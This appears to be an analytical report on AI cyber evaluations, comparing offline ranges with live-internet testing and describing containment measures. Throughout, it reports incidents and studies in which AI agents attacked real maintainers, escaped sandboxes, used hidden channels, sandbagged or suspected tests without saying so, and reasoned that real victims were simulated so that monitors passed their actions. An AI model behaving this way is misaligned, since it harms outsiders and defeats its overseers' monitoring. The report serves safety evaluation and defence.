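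Cyber evaluators can borrow this method for the advisory. They know which flaw is on the server, so they can store the pages that describe it among thousands of irrelevant ones. This works less well for an open-ended range, where an agent may try an attack nobody planned for and need documents that weren't stored. An agent may also miss a stored advisory because the evaluator's search engine ranks it too low, while a commercial search engine would have put it first.

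### Names, mail and code hosting

The agent now has the advisory and the tool, and it attacks the server. This step loses the least from being run offline because the target can be the same program that real companies run, with the same flaw, so the tool works or fails for the same reasons it would outside the test.

The services around a target also need to be simulated. A range usually has its own name server, which turns names such as the fictional company's web address into the addresses of simulated machines. If a fictional target shares its name with a real domain, as in Irregular's test of an OpenAI model, the local name server sends the agent to the simulated machine. Blocking all other routes protects the real site if the agent tries to reach it directly. The name server must answer every request itself, because passing unknown names to the public system could give the agent a path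 to the internet. OpenAI's September escape also involved a misconfigured name server.

A mail server inside the range can accept messages to any address and deliver them to simulated mailboxes. A code-hosting program on the same network can let the agent open accounts, copy projects and submit changes. AISI's later simulated supply-chain test shows that evaluators can study attacks on software projects without involving a real project.

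Cyber exercises for people have used such imitations for years. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, for example, publishes free tools for offline exercises. TopGen runs many imitation websites on one machine, along with name lookup and email. GreyBox simulates the network routes that connect an exercise to its imitation internet, and GHOSTS simulates employees who browse, send email and edit documents. These tools make a closed network behave more like a connected one and give defenders realistic traffic to sort through.

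Most of these imitations, however, leave out much of the real service. A copy of GitHub with 50 projects lets an agent submit malicious code, but it lacks the years of discussion an agent could study before choosing a project, and the strangers who might notice the attack. An imitation hosting company can test whether an agent can fill in an order form, but not whether it would pass a real company's payment and fraud checks. An evaluator can also imitate a cloud provider's sign-in system, but a flaw in the imitation is not evidence that the real system has one.

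### People who respond

The simplest simulated employee follows a script, for example by opening a set share of the attachments it receives. This can test whether an agent can write an email, attach a file and continue the attack after somebody opens it. It can't measure how persuasive the agent is, because the evaluator sets how often employees open attachments. If each simulated employee has a 20% chance of opening the file, an agent that emails ten of them will get at least one to open it about 89% of the time. If the evaluator sets the chance at 5%, the same ten emails will get at least one employee to open the file about 40% of the time.

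A language model can play the employee instead. It can ask the agent questions, refuse its requests, and change its answers. But it may accept claims that a person would doubt, or flag oddities that a busy person would miss. To find out which, the evaluator would have to compare its responses with those of people who had agreed to take part.

Volunteers give better evidence, but they know they are in a study. A volunteer who expects strange emails will probably read them more carefully than an open-source maintainer clearing messages at the end of the day. An evaluator could reduce this effect, but not remove it, by running the study over several months and not saying when the emails will arrive. Volunteers are also slow to recruit, so they suit occasional studies better than tests in the last few days before a release.

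An evaluator simulating the project in AISI's July incident would naturally include a maintainer, since the attack targeted the maintainers, but would be much less likely to include a suspicious stranger like the one who posted a warning. Simulated people can show what an agent tries, including whether it lies or continues after a refusal, but they're poor evidence of how often those attempts would work.

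### The cost of upkeep

Every substitute needs maintenance. Someone has to update packages, replace old pages, repair simulated services and check that none of them has opened a route to the internet. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That statement covers all of its security work, including the review of each type of research run, so it doesn't show how much expense or delay comes from a stored copy of the web alone.

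OpenAI's thousands of researchers keep changing their environments, and each change may require a package or page that the offline collection lacks. An institute with a few cyber ranges has fewer changes to keep up with, but also fewer engineers. Evaluators could share the work by maintaining one dated collection of packages and pages, which would also make their scores easier to compare. However, a mistake in the shared collection would affect all of them, and developers could train on the collection if it became public. It seems sensible to share ordinary documentation and packages, while each evaluator keeps its own targets and task-specific pages private.

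### Which losses can be made good

A substitute works best when the evaluator can list what the agent will need. Tools, manuals, known advisories, name lookup and email within a company all meet that condition reasonably well. If an evaluator leaves them out to save effort and its agents fail because a package is missing, the omission caused the failure, not the cutoff. The example task can run entirely offline if somebody has stored the advisory and the model either has a stored copy of the tool or can write it.

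Offline copies and simulated services can only partly replace internet access for long research tasks and tasks that use cloud services. The evaluator can add pages and improve the simulations, but when a model fails, there will still be some doubt about whether something missing caused the failure.

Reconnaissance looks like the hardest task to reproduce offline, because it depends on details that nobody planned. An evaluator could recover a good part of the test, without exposing anyone who hadn't agreed to it, by getting a real organisation's permission to copy its public website, job advertisements and technical documents and giving the agent the copies offline. These would contain accidental clues that the author of a fictional company would never think to write. The evaluator would still have to remove employees' personal information or get permission to use it, and the agent couldn't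 probe the organisation's live servers.

No offline substitute can show how an unsuspecting stranger would respond to an agent. A convincing test would have to deceive people who didn't know they were taking part, which would raise the same consent problem with or without the internet.

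## Whether offline tests predict behaviour on the live internet

A simulated maintainer can stand in for a real one only if the model treats the two alike. How much this matters depends on whether the test measures capability (what the model can do when directed to attack) or propensity (what it tends to do unprompted, such as whether it attacks a stranger when its assigned target proves too hard).

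In a capability test, whether the model believes its surroundings are real matters little. An attack on a server works or fails for technical reasons, whatever the model thinks of the company that supposedly owns it. The main exception is sandbagging, in which a model that recognises a test deliberately does worse than it could. (AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in late 2025, according to its list of posts.) Cutting internet access therefore affects capability tests mainly by removing tools and information, and evaluators can put many of those back.

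In a propensity test, cutting internet access can change the behaviour being measured. A model that works out that nobody outside the sealed range can get hurt may act differently from one that thinks it is dealing with real people.

### How a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Closed environments offer many clues. In one incident Anthropic investigated, the internal research model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether its internet was real. It noticed that some replies were implausibly fast and that a well-known public storage site was missing, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. That was wrong, but the same observations would have led it to the right answer on a range built from saved pages and local servers. Simulated people can also reveal a test, because a language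 model writes their messages and they can sound machine-written.

Training may add to the suspicion, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. The company thinks its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

An agent can work out who owns its sandbox, and if the owner is a government testing institute, the agent has strong evidence that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI, one such institute, reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

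A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual because it believes somebody is grading its conduct, or worse because it believes the people around it don't exist. Either good or bad conduct in a closed test might therefore disappear outside it.

Evaluators can reduce the clues that a model is being tested. In November 2025 AISI described a new scaffold, built on Anthropic's open-source testing tool Petri, that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often than they did with Petri alone. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test but wrote nothing about it in its reasoning. Anthropic found this with interpretability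 tools, which examine a model's internal activity instead of its text.

A short closed test can mislead for reasons other than awareness. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had found long, networked runs hard to test in so little time.

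### What the July agent wrote about its surroundings

In AISI's July incident, the agent was on the real internet and partly realised it. iTnews quotes its reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet the agent seems to have treated the two developers it targeted as part of the exercise, when they were real people.

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks it has permission. When Anthropic paused a transcript of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company at various points and asked about the target, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted in every sample that it had none. Making the company look more real didn't change the model's behaviour. Adding a notice that prohibited access cut the share of replays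 in which it accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading.

A statement like "these developers are part of the exercise" is hard to interpret because at least three explanations fit the same transcript. The model may have made an honest mistake, it may have reached the conclusion because that let it continue, or it may have written the sentence without having any internal state that corresponds to a belief. When Anthropic first explained its incidents, it drew strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, and it now says it should not have done so.

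In September Anthropic tried to separate these possibilities for the Mythos 5 run that had published a malicious package:

- **Evidence out of context.** Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions.
- **Questions during the run.** Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Around the time the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.
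- **Private answers.** The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when Anthropic told it that no operator would read the reply.
- **Follow-up challenges.** When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

These results make it hard to argue that the model weighed the evidence and made an innocent mistake, but they don't establish deliberate deceit. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it calls its interpretability results inconclusive on their own.

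Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, then let the model continue. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs with or without them. It abandoned the upload only when Anthropic added a line stating explicitly that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

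When a model misbehaves in a closed range, its belief that the range is fake and nobody is there is a poor reason to expect better conduct elsewhere. Mythos 5 said much the same on the live internet, where it was false, and making the setting look more real barely changed what it did.

### The two investigations of 23 October

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the July incident on 23 October. AISI (2026) asked how alignment failures had contributed to it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation, ran models in it, and studied the models' actions and reasoning.

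The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains the method. Long runs overflow a model's working memory, so the agent periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. AISI wrote a standard summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far and started the model from there. In some runs the researchers let it continue, and in others they asked it whether going ahead with the attack would do harm. They also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

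The edits didn't lower the attack rate. As in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express, its unsound justifications always supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models.

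This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the package upload, but the position of the statement may explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI put its correction in a summary of past events, where it may have had less effect. The two experiments also involved different attacks, so this explanation is only a guess.

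In its October investigation, Anthropic replayed the July transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Arghire (2026) summarises the company's verdict in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* as severe overreach and dishonesty. The high replay rate suggests that the attack was likely once the run had reached that point. It can't be compared with the July failure rate of roughly one run in five, because most of those runs may never have reached that point.

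The other models' low rates should also be treated with some caution, because a replay makes a model continue a run that Mythos 5 wrote. A different model might never have reached that decision, or might have found the earlier steps strange. Anthropic had warned in September that its single-turn replays did not reliably show how newer models would behave from the start.

Both investigations also have a limit that no edit can remove, because their targets were not real. AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was real, but if the model disbelieved this, it was correct, however poor its reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misconduct in simulations as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it knows the setting is simulated. The July incident supports that advice, since a model made the same excuse when real people were involved.

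The excuse that a run is a simulation can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the malicious-package run, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the model's actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

### Better training, or better recognition of tests

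XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic had already argued in September that training was the reason, so AISI presumably stresses recognition.

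How well a good offline result predicts behaviour on the live internet depends on why the models improved. If training caused the improvement, it should carry over at least in part. If the models behaved well because they recognised a test, the improvement could disappear on the live internet.

Anthropic's September simulations give a wider comparison, in which an automated auditor set up each scenario and played the outside world:

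| Scenario and behaviour counted | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF task with no solution in scope: at least one severely harmful action | 21% | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding task blocked by the sandbox: an attempt to get out | 56% | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack: carrying it out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

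On the CTF task, the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than a stage in steady progress. The sandbox results are closer to a trend.

The best evidence for the training explanation comes from a controlled comparison. Anthropic had left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including tasks that are impossible by design and reward the model for honestly giving up. It later continued training a half-trained copy of the model with more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

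Since both versions came from the same copy, the training probably caused most of the difference. What the training taught is less certain, because Anthropic measured the effect in simulations. Practice on deliberately impossible tasks could teach a model to stop when it is blocked, but it could also teach the model to recognise when a task is deliberately impossible.

Another of Anthropic's findings counts against the recognition explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were simulated, and they took severely harmful actions only in runs where they did say so. If recognising a simulation had restrained them, the harmful runs should have been those in which they believed their surroundings were real. An advocate of the recognition explanation could reply that a model may notice it is being graded without writing this down, as Mythos Preview did,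 and that noticing a grader is different from thinking the victims are fake.

Replays of the real incidents are a more realistic test of the newer models because the text came from the actual internet. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the harmful next step in roughly 75% to 85% of samples on each of three transcripts. Opus 5 declined every time on one transcript, about half the time on another and almost never on the third, where it did worse than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1's improvement therefore looks fairly general, while Opus 5's seems to depend heavily on the situation.

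An evaluator could test the two explanations by running one scenario in several versions, each with fewer signs that it is a test than the last. If the model behaves worse as the signs disappear, it was probably relying on them, while steady behaviour would favour the training explanation. A way to measure suspicion that the model doesn't state would also let the evaluator check that the edits had worked.

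### The September simulation of a supply-chain attack

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* on 28 September, and The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the task's scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole setting was simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

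The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If AISI ran each model 48 times, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

This is the clearest sign that an offline test can bring out the conduct that caused alarm in July. AISI had discovered that conduct by accident, in an incident that harmed real maintainers. Two months later, it observed similar conduct in a different company's model and compared that model with its predecessor, without exposing anyone. The result counts against the claim that such behaviour appears only online.

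It is less clear what the figures show about Astra's character, because they count completed attacks, and completing one takes ability as well as willingness. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded about one time in five, they would score about 29% and 6% despite being equally willing. A count of attempts would be a better measure of willingness.

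OpenAI says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation. Both results could be right, because OpenAI was summarising many kinds of restriction and AISI studied one kind of attack with the filters off. Still, a reader who had seen only OpenAI's summary would have expected Astra to do better in the simulation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also notes scope violations in independent tests of the model.

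OpenAI later qualified its findings in a 9 September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests. The update warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### From a simulated rate to a live one

None of these percentages predicts what a model would do online. Anthropic's auditor tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often a deployed model meets an impossible task with unclear permissions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's simulated runs and an unsanctioned action in 21% of AISI's live ones. The tasks and the definitions of misconduct differed, so the ratio of the two rates means very little.

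Sol's rates look closer, at 6.3% in simulation and about 3% (one bad run in 35) on the live internet. But this agreement is weak evidence, because with so few runs the true live rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, even if the runs had been independent.

Offline tests have done better at picking out the worst model, although only after the fact. Anthropic's June system card rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the CTF simulation that Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. That simulation was also offline, so being offline doesn't explain why the June tests were wrong. Anthropic says it had never tried a cyber exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. For its next models, Anthropic has since raised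 its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

AISI's September test also came after an incident had shown what to look for. Evaluators have good evidence that they can reproduce a known kind of misconduct in a closed environment, but much less evidence that they would have thought to test for it before it had occurred. An unfamiliar behaviour may appear in a simulation only if somebody happens to build the situation that provokes it.

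## How containment is built before access returns

Evaluators may not discover every dangerous behaviour in advance, so containment has to work against behaviour nobody predicted. AISI's process of 1 October is a useful example because the institute lists each measure and says which are unfinished. AISI is using these measures for cyber tests with the internet off. If it reconnects agents later, it will have to replace the complete block on traffic with a filter, and the other measures will have to stop more dangerous behaviour.

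### Two blocks on outgoing traffic

AISI blocks outgoing traffic both inside the sandbox, where the agent's commands run, and on the network of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. If someone starts a sandbox with the wrong settings, the block on the host's network should still stop its traffic. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox onto the host should also have no route to the internet.

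A second block might have prevented Irregular's incidents, where a single misconfiguration put models online. It also addresses part of what went wrong at OpenAI in July. OpenAI says its models moved through the company's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. Blocking traffic at the host level leaves fewer such machines for models to reach.

Neither block can stop traffic that the evaluator has to allow, such as the link to the developer's servers. They also don't stop communication that doesn't use the network, such as the hidden channel through a processor's cache that OpenAI's agents found.

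### Why the blocks have to be independent

Suppose each block fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, both blocks fail in the same run with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 runs. If the failures are related, the second number has to be the chance that the second block fails *given that the first has failed*, which can be far higher than 1%. The table shows what this does to an evaluator that performs 3,000 runs.

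| How the failures are related | Both blocks fail | Expected number in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 run in 10,000 | 0.3 |
| One shared fault disables both in 1 run in 500, and other failures are unrelated | About 1 in 480 | 6 |
| The second fails half the time when the first does | 1 in 200 | 15 |
| They always fail together | 1 in 100 | 30 |

Each block still fails in one run out of 100 in every row. In the second row, the shared fault causes about 97% of the joint failures, so removing it would help far more than improving either block.

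Two blocks can easily end up sharing a fault by accident. An engineer might generate both from one template, so that a mistake in the template opens both, or one administrator's login might control both. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one test an internal OpenAI model found key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator login. An agent with such a login might be able to switch off several barriers at once.

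An agent's persistence also makes the barriers' failures less independent. After getting past one barrier, the agent may spend hours looking for a way past the next, so the 1% figure for ordinary runs no longer applies.

OpenAI has tried to make its layers more independent. SecurityWeek reports that the company redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised program or job running on its machines can't by itself open a route to the internet or internal networks. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

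### A monitor that can stop a step

AISI's third measure is a real-time monitor that follows the agent's work and can stop a step and refer it to a person. AISI had no such monitor in July. One would have had many chances to intervene in the worst run, from the malicious pull request to the emails sent under made-up names.

The human reviewer is there because many steps in a cyber test are ambiguous. A monitor that ended the run at every suspicious command would ruin a lot of legitimate tests. A reviewer who knows the cyber range can see when a command is aimed at a simulated server and let the agent continue.

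Human review takes time. If each run has 2,000 steps and the monitor refers one step in 500, reviewers would receive 488 referrals across 122 runs, the number in AISI's July test. At five minutes each, that is about 41 hours of work, which a small team could manage over several days. But GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so either a reviewer is available at night or the agent waits until morning. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may also stop looking closely.

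The monitor is most likely to miss a series of steps that each look ordinary. In July the Mythos 5 agent opened accounts, posted comments and edited old messages, as GitHub users do every day, but together these steps caused harm.

### A second monitor that reads only actions

AISI added a second monitor that receives the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but it can also mislead a monitor, as happened to one of Anthropic's when Mythos 5 talked of a simulation.

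Some misconduct is very hard to recognise from actions alone. For example, only the July agent's reasoning revealed that it had planned the timing of its second account's endorsement to look independent. An evaluator therefore has good reason to keep both monitors and to stop a step if either one flags it.

If the same AI model powers both monitors, they may miss the same things. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using models from different developers, or by adding a simple program that checks each destination against a list. Monitoring may also get harder over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

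### Prompts that state the scope

AISI now states the scope of the test in its prompts. The July prompts had gaps and, in some runs, errors. A clear and correct prompt should prevent some honest mistakes. It also gives monitors and reviewers a written standard for judging the model's steps.

A prompt can't stop an agent that ignores it or reasons its way around it. In Anthropic's replays, a notice prohibiting access reduced how often Opus 4.7 entered the real company's site but didn't stop it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), official guidance on cyber tests of AI models and agents, warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. AISI's order of work fits that advice because the prompt supplements barriers that don't depend on it.

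### Checks before the run starts

Before a run, AISI checks that the monitor is on and the network is off. This takes the least effort of its measures and perhaps gives the most benefit for that effort, because it addresses the failure behind Anthropic's four incidents. A working check would have shown, before the first command, that the models were online.

A check for internet access can only detect the routes it tests. In OpenAI's September failure, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. Diario TI reports that the agent tried and failed to reach search engines directly, then found that the environment's name-lookup service was passing queries to the outside. A check that only tried to open a website would have wrongly indicated that this environment was offline.

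The monitor can also be on without working. A better check would have a test program attempt a harmless forbidden action, such as contacting a server the evaluator owns, to confirm that the monitor stops it and that the alert reaches a person. Repeating the check during a run would catch settings that change after it starts, which matters when a run lasts two days.

### What AISI has yet to finish

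Two parts of AISI's process are incomplete: automatic quarantine, and a single platform for logs and alerts.

Automatic quarantine would isolate a machine without waiting for somebody to act. In July, AISI's staff needed up to an hour after the alert to end every run and isolate the machines. OpenAI's September incident shows why quarantine should be automatic and why it needs testing. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and stopping it by hand took more than two hours. The agent sent at least 20 queries to the outside chatbot.

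OpenAI therefore beat its 30-minute target for alerting staff, but the agent kept running for hours. Containment speed should be measured by how long it takes to stop the agent from acting.

Quarantining a machine can't take back anything it has already sent out. Cutting off the machine that published Mythos 5's package would not have removed the package from the 15 systems that installed it. A false alarm could also spoil a long run. An evaluator could limit the loss by freezing the machine in its current state, so that the run can continue if a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

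The second unfinished part would bring logs and alerts together on one platform. In July, AISI's security monitoring raised the first alert after detecting odd traffic, but the evidence of the attack on the maintainers was in the evaluation transcripts, and people had to connect the two. Axios reports that OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but they did not lead anyone to stop the later tests. A shared platform would make people more likely to notice that separate oddities are related, though they would still have to act on what they noticed.

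A logging platform can't help with actions that never reach its logs. Diario TI reports that a pilot review earlier in 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The platform also needs a link to the machines it records, and the evaluator has to secure that link too. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool for studying runs afterwards, which helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

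### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic has relied more on classifiers than AISI has, perhaps because it has to cover much more than cyber ranges. AISI's monitor refers a step to a person, who can presumably let the run continue. The escape classifier that Anthropic introduced in August ends the task as soon as it flags an attempt, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The run is lost, but no one has to be available to review it. This suits a company running many short tasks, but AISI's method wastes less when a single run takes two days and costs hundreds of dollars.

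By October, Anthropic had measures to detect and block the kinds of web misconduct it had found. Search Engine Journal reports that they are active in most evaluations and in the company's internal use of its frontier models as agents. The internal measures address cases like the one in which a researcher's own copy of Mythos 5 took paid data without paying. Evaluations without these measures depend on the internet cutoff alone.

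Anthropic has also restricted what Claude can do with web tools such as its fetch feature, which retrieves pages. Some of these tools already limited the length of web addresses, partly to prevent injection attacks, in which someone hides commands in what looks like ordinary input. Models evaded this limit with URL shorteners, because it restricted the form of a request but still let them send it to any site. Tighter tools can also control the destination, but a permitted page may still contain a form, as the Philadelphia police page did.

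The planned move to central infrastructure addresses a different weakness. If staff run agents on many separately configured machines, the company has to find every bad setting. With central machines, engineers can fix a setting once for everybody, but a mistake can also affect everybody, much as one evaluation scenario at Irregular affected several developers.

According to Dey, Anthropic sets three conditions for outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards: isolated systems with no internet by default, security checks before testing begins, and observation of the models throughout. These closely resemble AISI's measures. They would have prevented the misunderstanding with Irregular if someone had carried out the checks, but putting a condition in an agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

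Anthropic also changed its training. It flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for problems such as reward hacking and rebuilt the system. It paused some higher-risk exercises while it added a way to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. These changes support containment, though they aren't strictly part of it, because monitoring is less useful when a model has learned to hide from it.

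### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI's network is the hardest to close because its researchers use it for training as well as testing. The company reduced the number of connections and put several layers of protection around the rest. Diario TI lists restricted containers (lightweight isolated environments for programs), small virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters, separated networks and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity.

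These measures respond to a July attack that got past more than one barrier, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. Engadget reports that OpenAI has since added checks for agents that try to coordinate. Limiting which agents may contact one another should also make an attack by hundreds of agents harder to organise.

To test its containment, OpenAI then had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave them code and configuration details, and goals such as reaching an outside server or passing information between environments meant to stay separate. The red-teaming exposed weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. The exercise was demanding because most agents under test would have less information than these attackers. Using copies protects outsiders, but a copy can differ from the live system, particularly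 when thousands of researchers keep changing the original.

The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. That could mean that few remained, or that these models could not find the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. Its best current models can test the boundary only against attackers as capable as they are, and the model in training may be more capable. ETV Bharat quotes the company as saying it has reserved substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming, which is a sensible response.

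OpenAI patched its own systems and reported its findings to the vendors of the faulty software. This also helps other evaluators that use the same products, but only once the vendor releases a corrected version and they install it. Diario TI describes a flaw in a widely used compression library. The maintainers corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but didn't release corrected versions until 21 October. An evaluator that installed every official update in the meantime would still have had the flaw.

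### Who approves, watches, stops and tells

Many of these measures end by alerting a person, so evaluators also have to decide who gets the alert and what that person is allowed to do.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by Hurel and colleagues, sorts controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. If Anthropic and Irregular had done this for the internet connection, one of them would have been responsible for checking it. The framework doesn't cover how a developer should share duties with a government body like AISI, because it is limited to private evaluators and independent researchers. Its seven risk categories, which include model theft and stolen credentials, mostly concern threats to the model and its developer. None is named for an agent attacking outsiders, and such an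 attack happened two months after the report appeared.

The person who approves live access should be able to refuse it. *Securing AI testing environments* is written primarily for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests, such as chief information security officers. They seem the right people to decide, because the team running a test needs its results and will usually have a deadline. Each approval should also expire when the test ends. The guidance similarly recommends that credentials be short-lived and easy to revoke. A tested agent that found an old key would then get little from it.

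The person watching a run has to understand the range well enough to judge any step referred to them, and has to stay on duty while the agent is working. They also need the authority and the means to stop the run without asking anyone. OpenAI's September incident showed that seeing an alert quickly isn't enough. *Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. Such a test might have revealed before the incident that OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work.

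Telling affected parties has been the least consistent part of the response. OpenAI says AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and told the company on 3 August. The Philadelphia police waited more than two months to hear about the false tip. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations since July about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Handling that many notices well requires a procedure prepared in advance.

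The organisation whose machines ran the agent is usually best placed to send the first warning, because it has the logs. It should send the warning before it and the developer have agreed on who was at fault. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a piece of code needs to know that an AI agent wrote it, but can find out later which company misconfigured what.

### What containment costs

AISI took about nine weeks from its first alert to complete the first phase, using several teams and help from the NCSC. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy projects, according to Dey. OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned frontier run for longer.

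Computing may be a smaller part of the total cost of red-teaming than the number of tokens suggests. Diario TI, citing Interesting Engineering, reports that OpenAI's campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that rate, every hundred billion tokens would cost around $230,000. This is a rough estimate, because prices vary with the model and the kind of token. OpenAI can easily afford the tokens, and it probably spent more on the engineers who fixed what the agents found. For a small testing firm, the tokens alone could use up a large part of a year's budget.

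AISI is concerned that smaller evaluators may be unable to build containment like its own. If they can't meet Anthropic's conditions for outside testers, they will lose access to the models that most need independent testing. If developers relax the conditions for smaller evaluators, the next accident could start at one of them, which would also hurt outside scrutiny.

Physically disconnecting the machines doesn't avoid the expense. Steven Adler doubted whether an air gap is worth its cost, but he was discussing whole data centres. A small evaluator has few machines to disconnect. If it tests a closed model, however, the model runs on the developer's servers, so the evaluator can't disconnect completely unless the developer hands over the model or lets the evaluator work inside the developer's facility.

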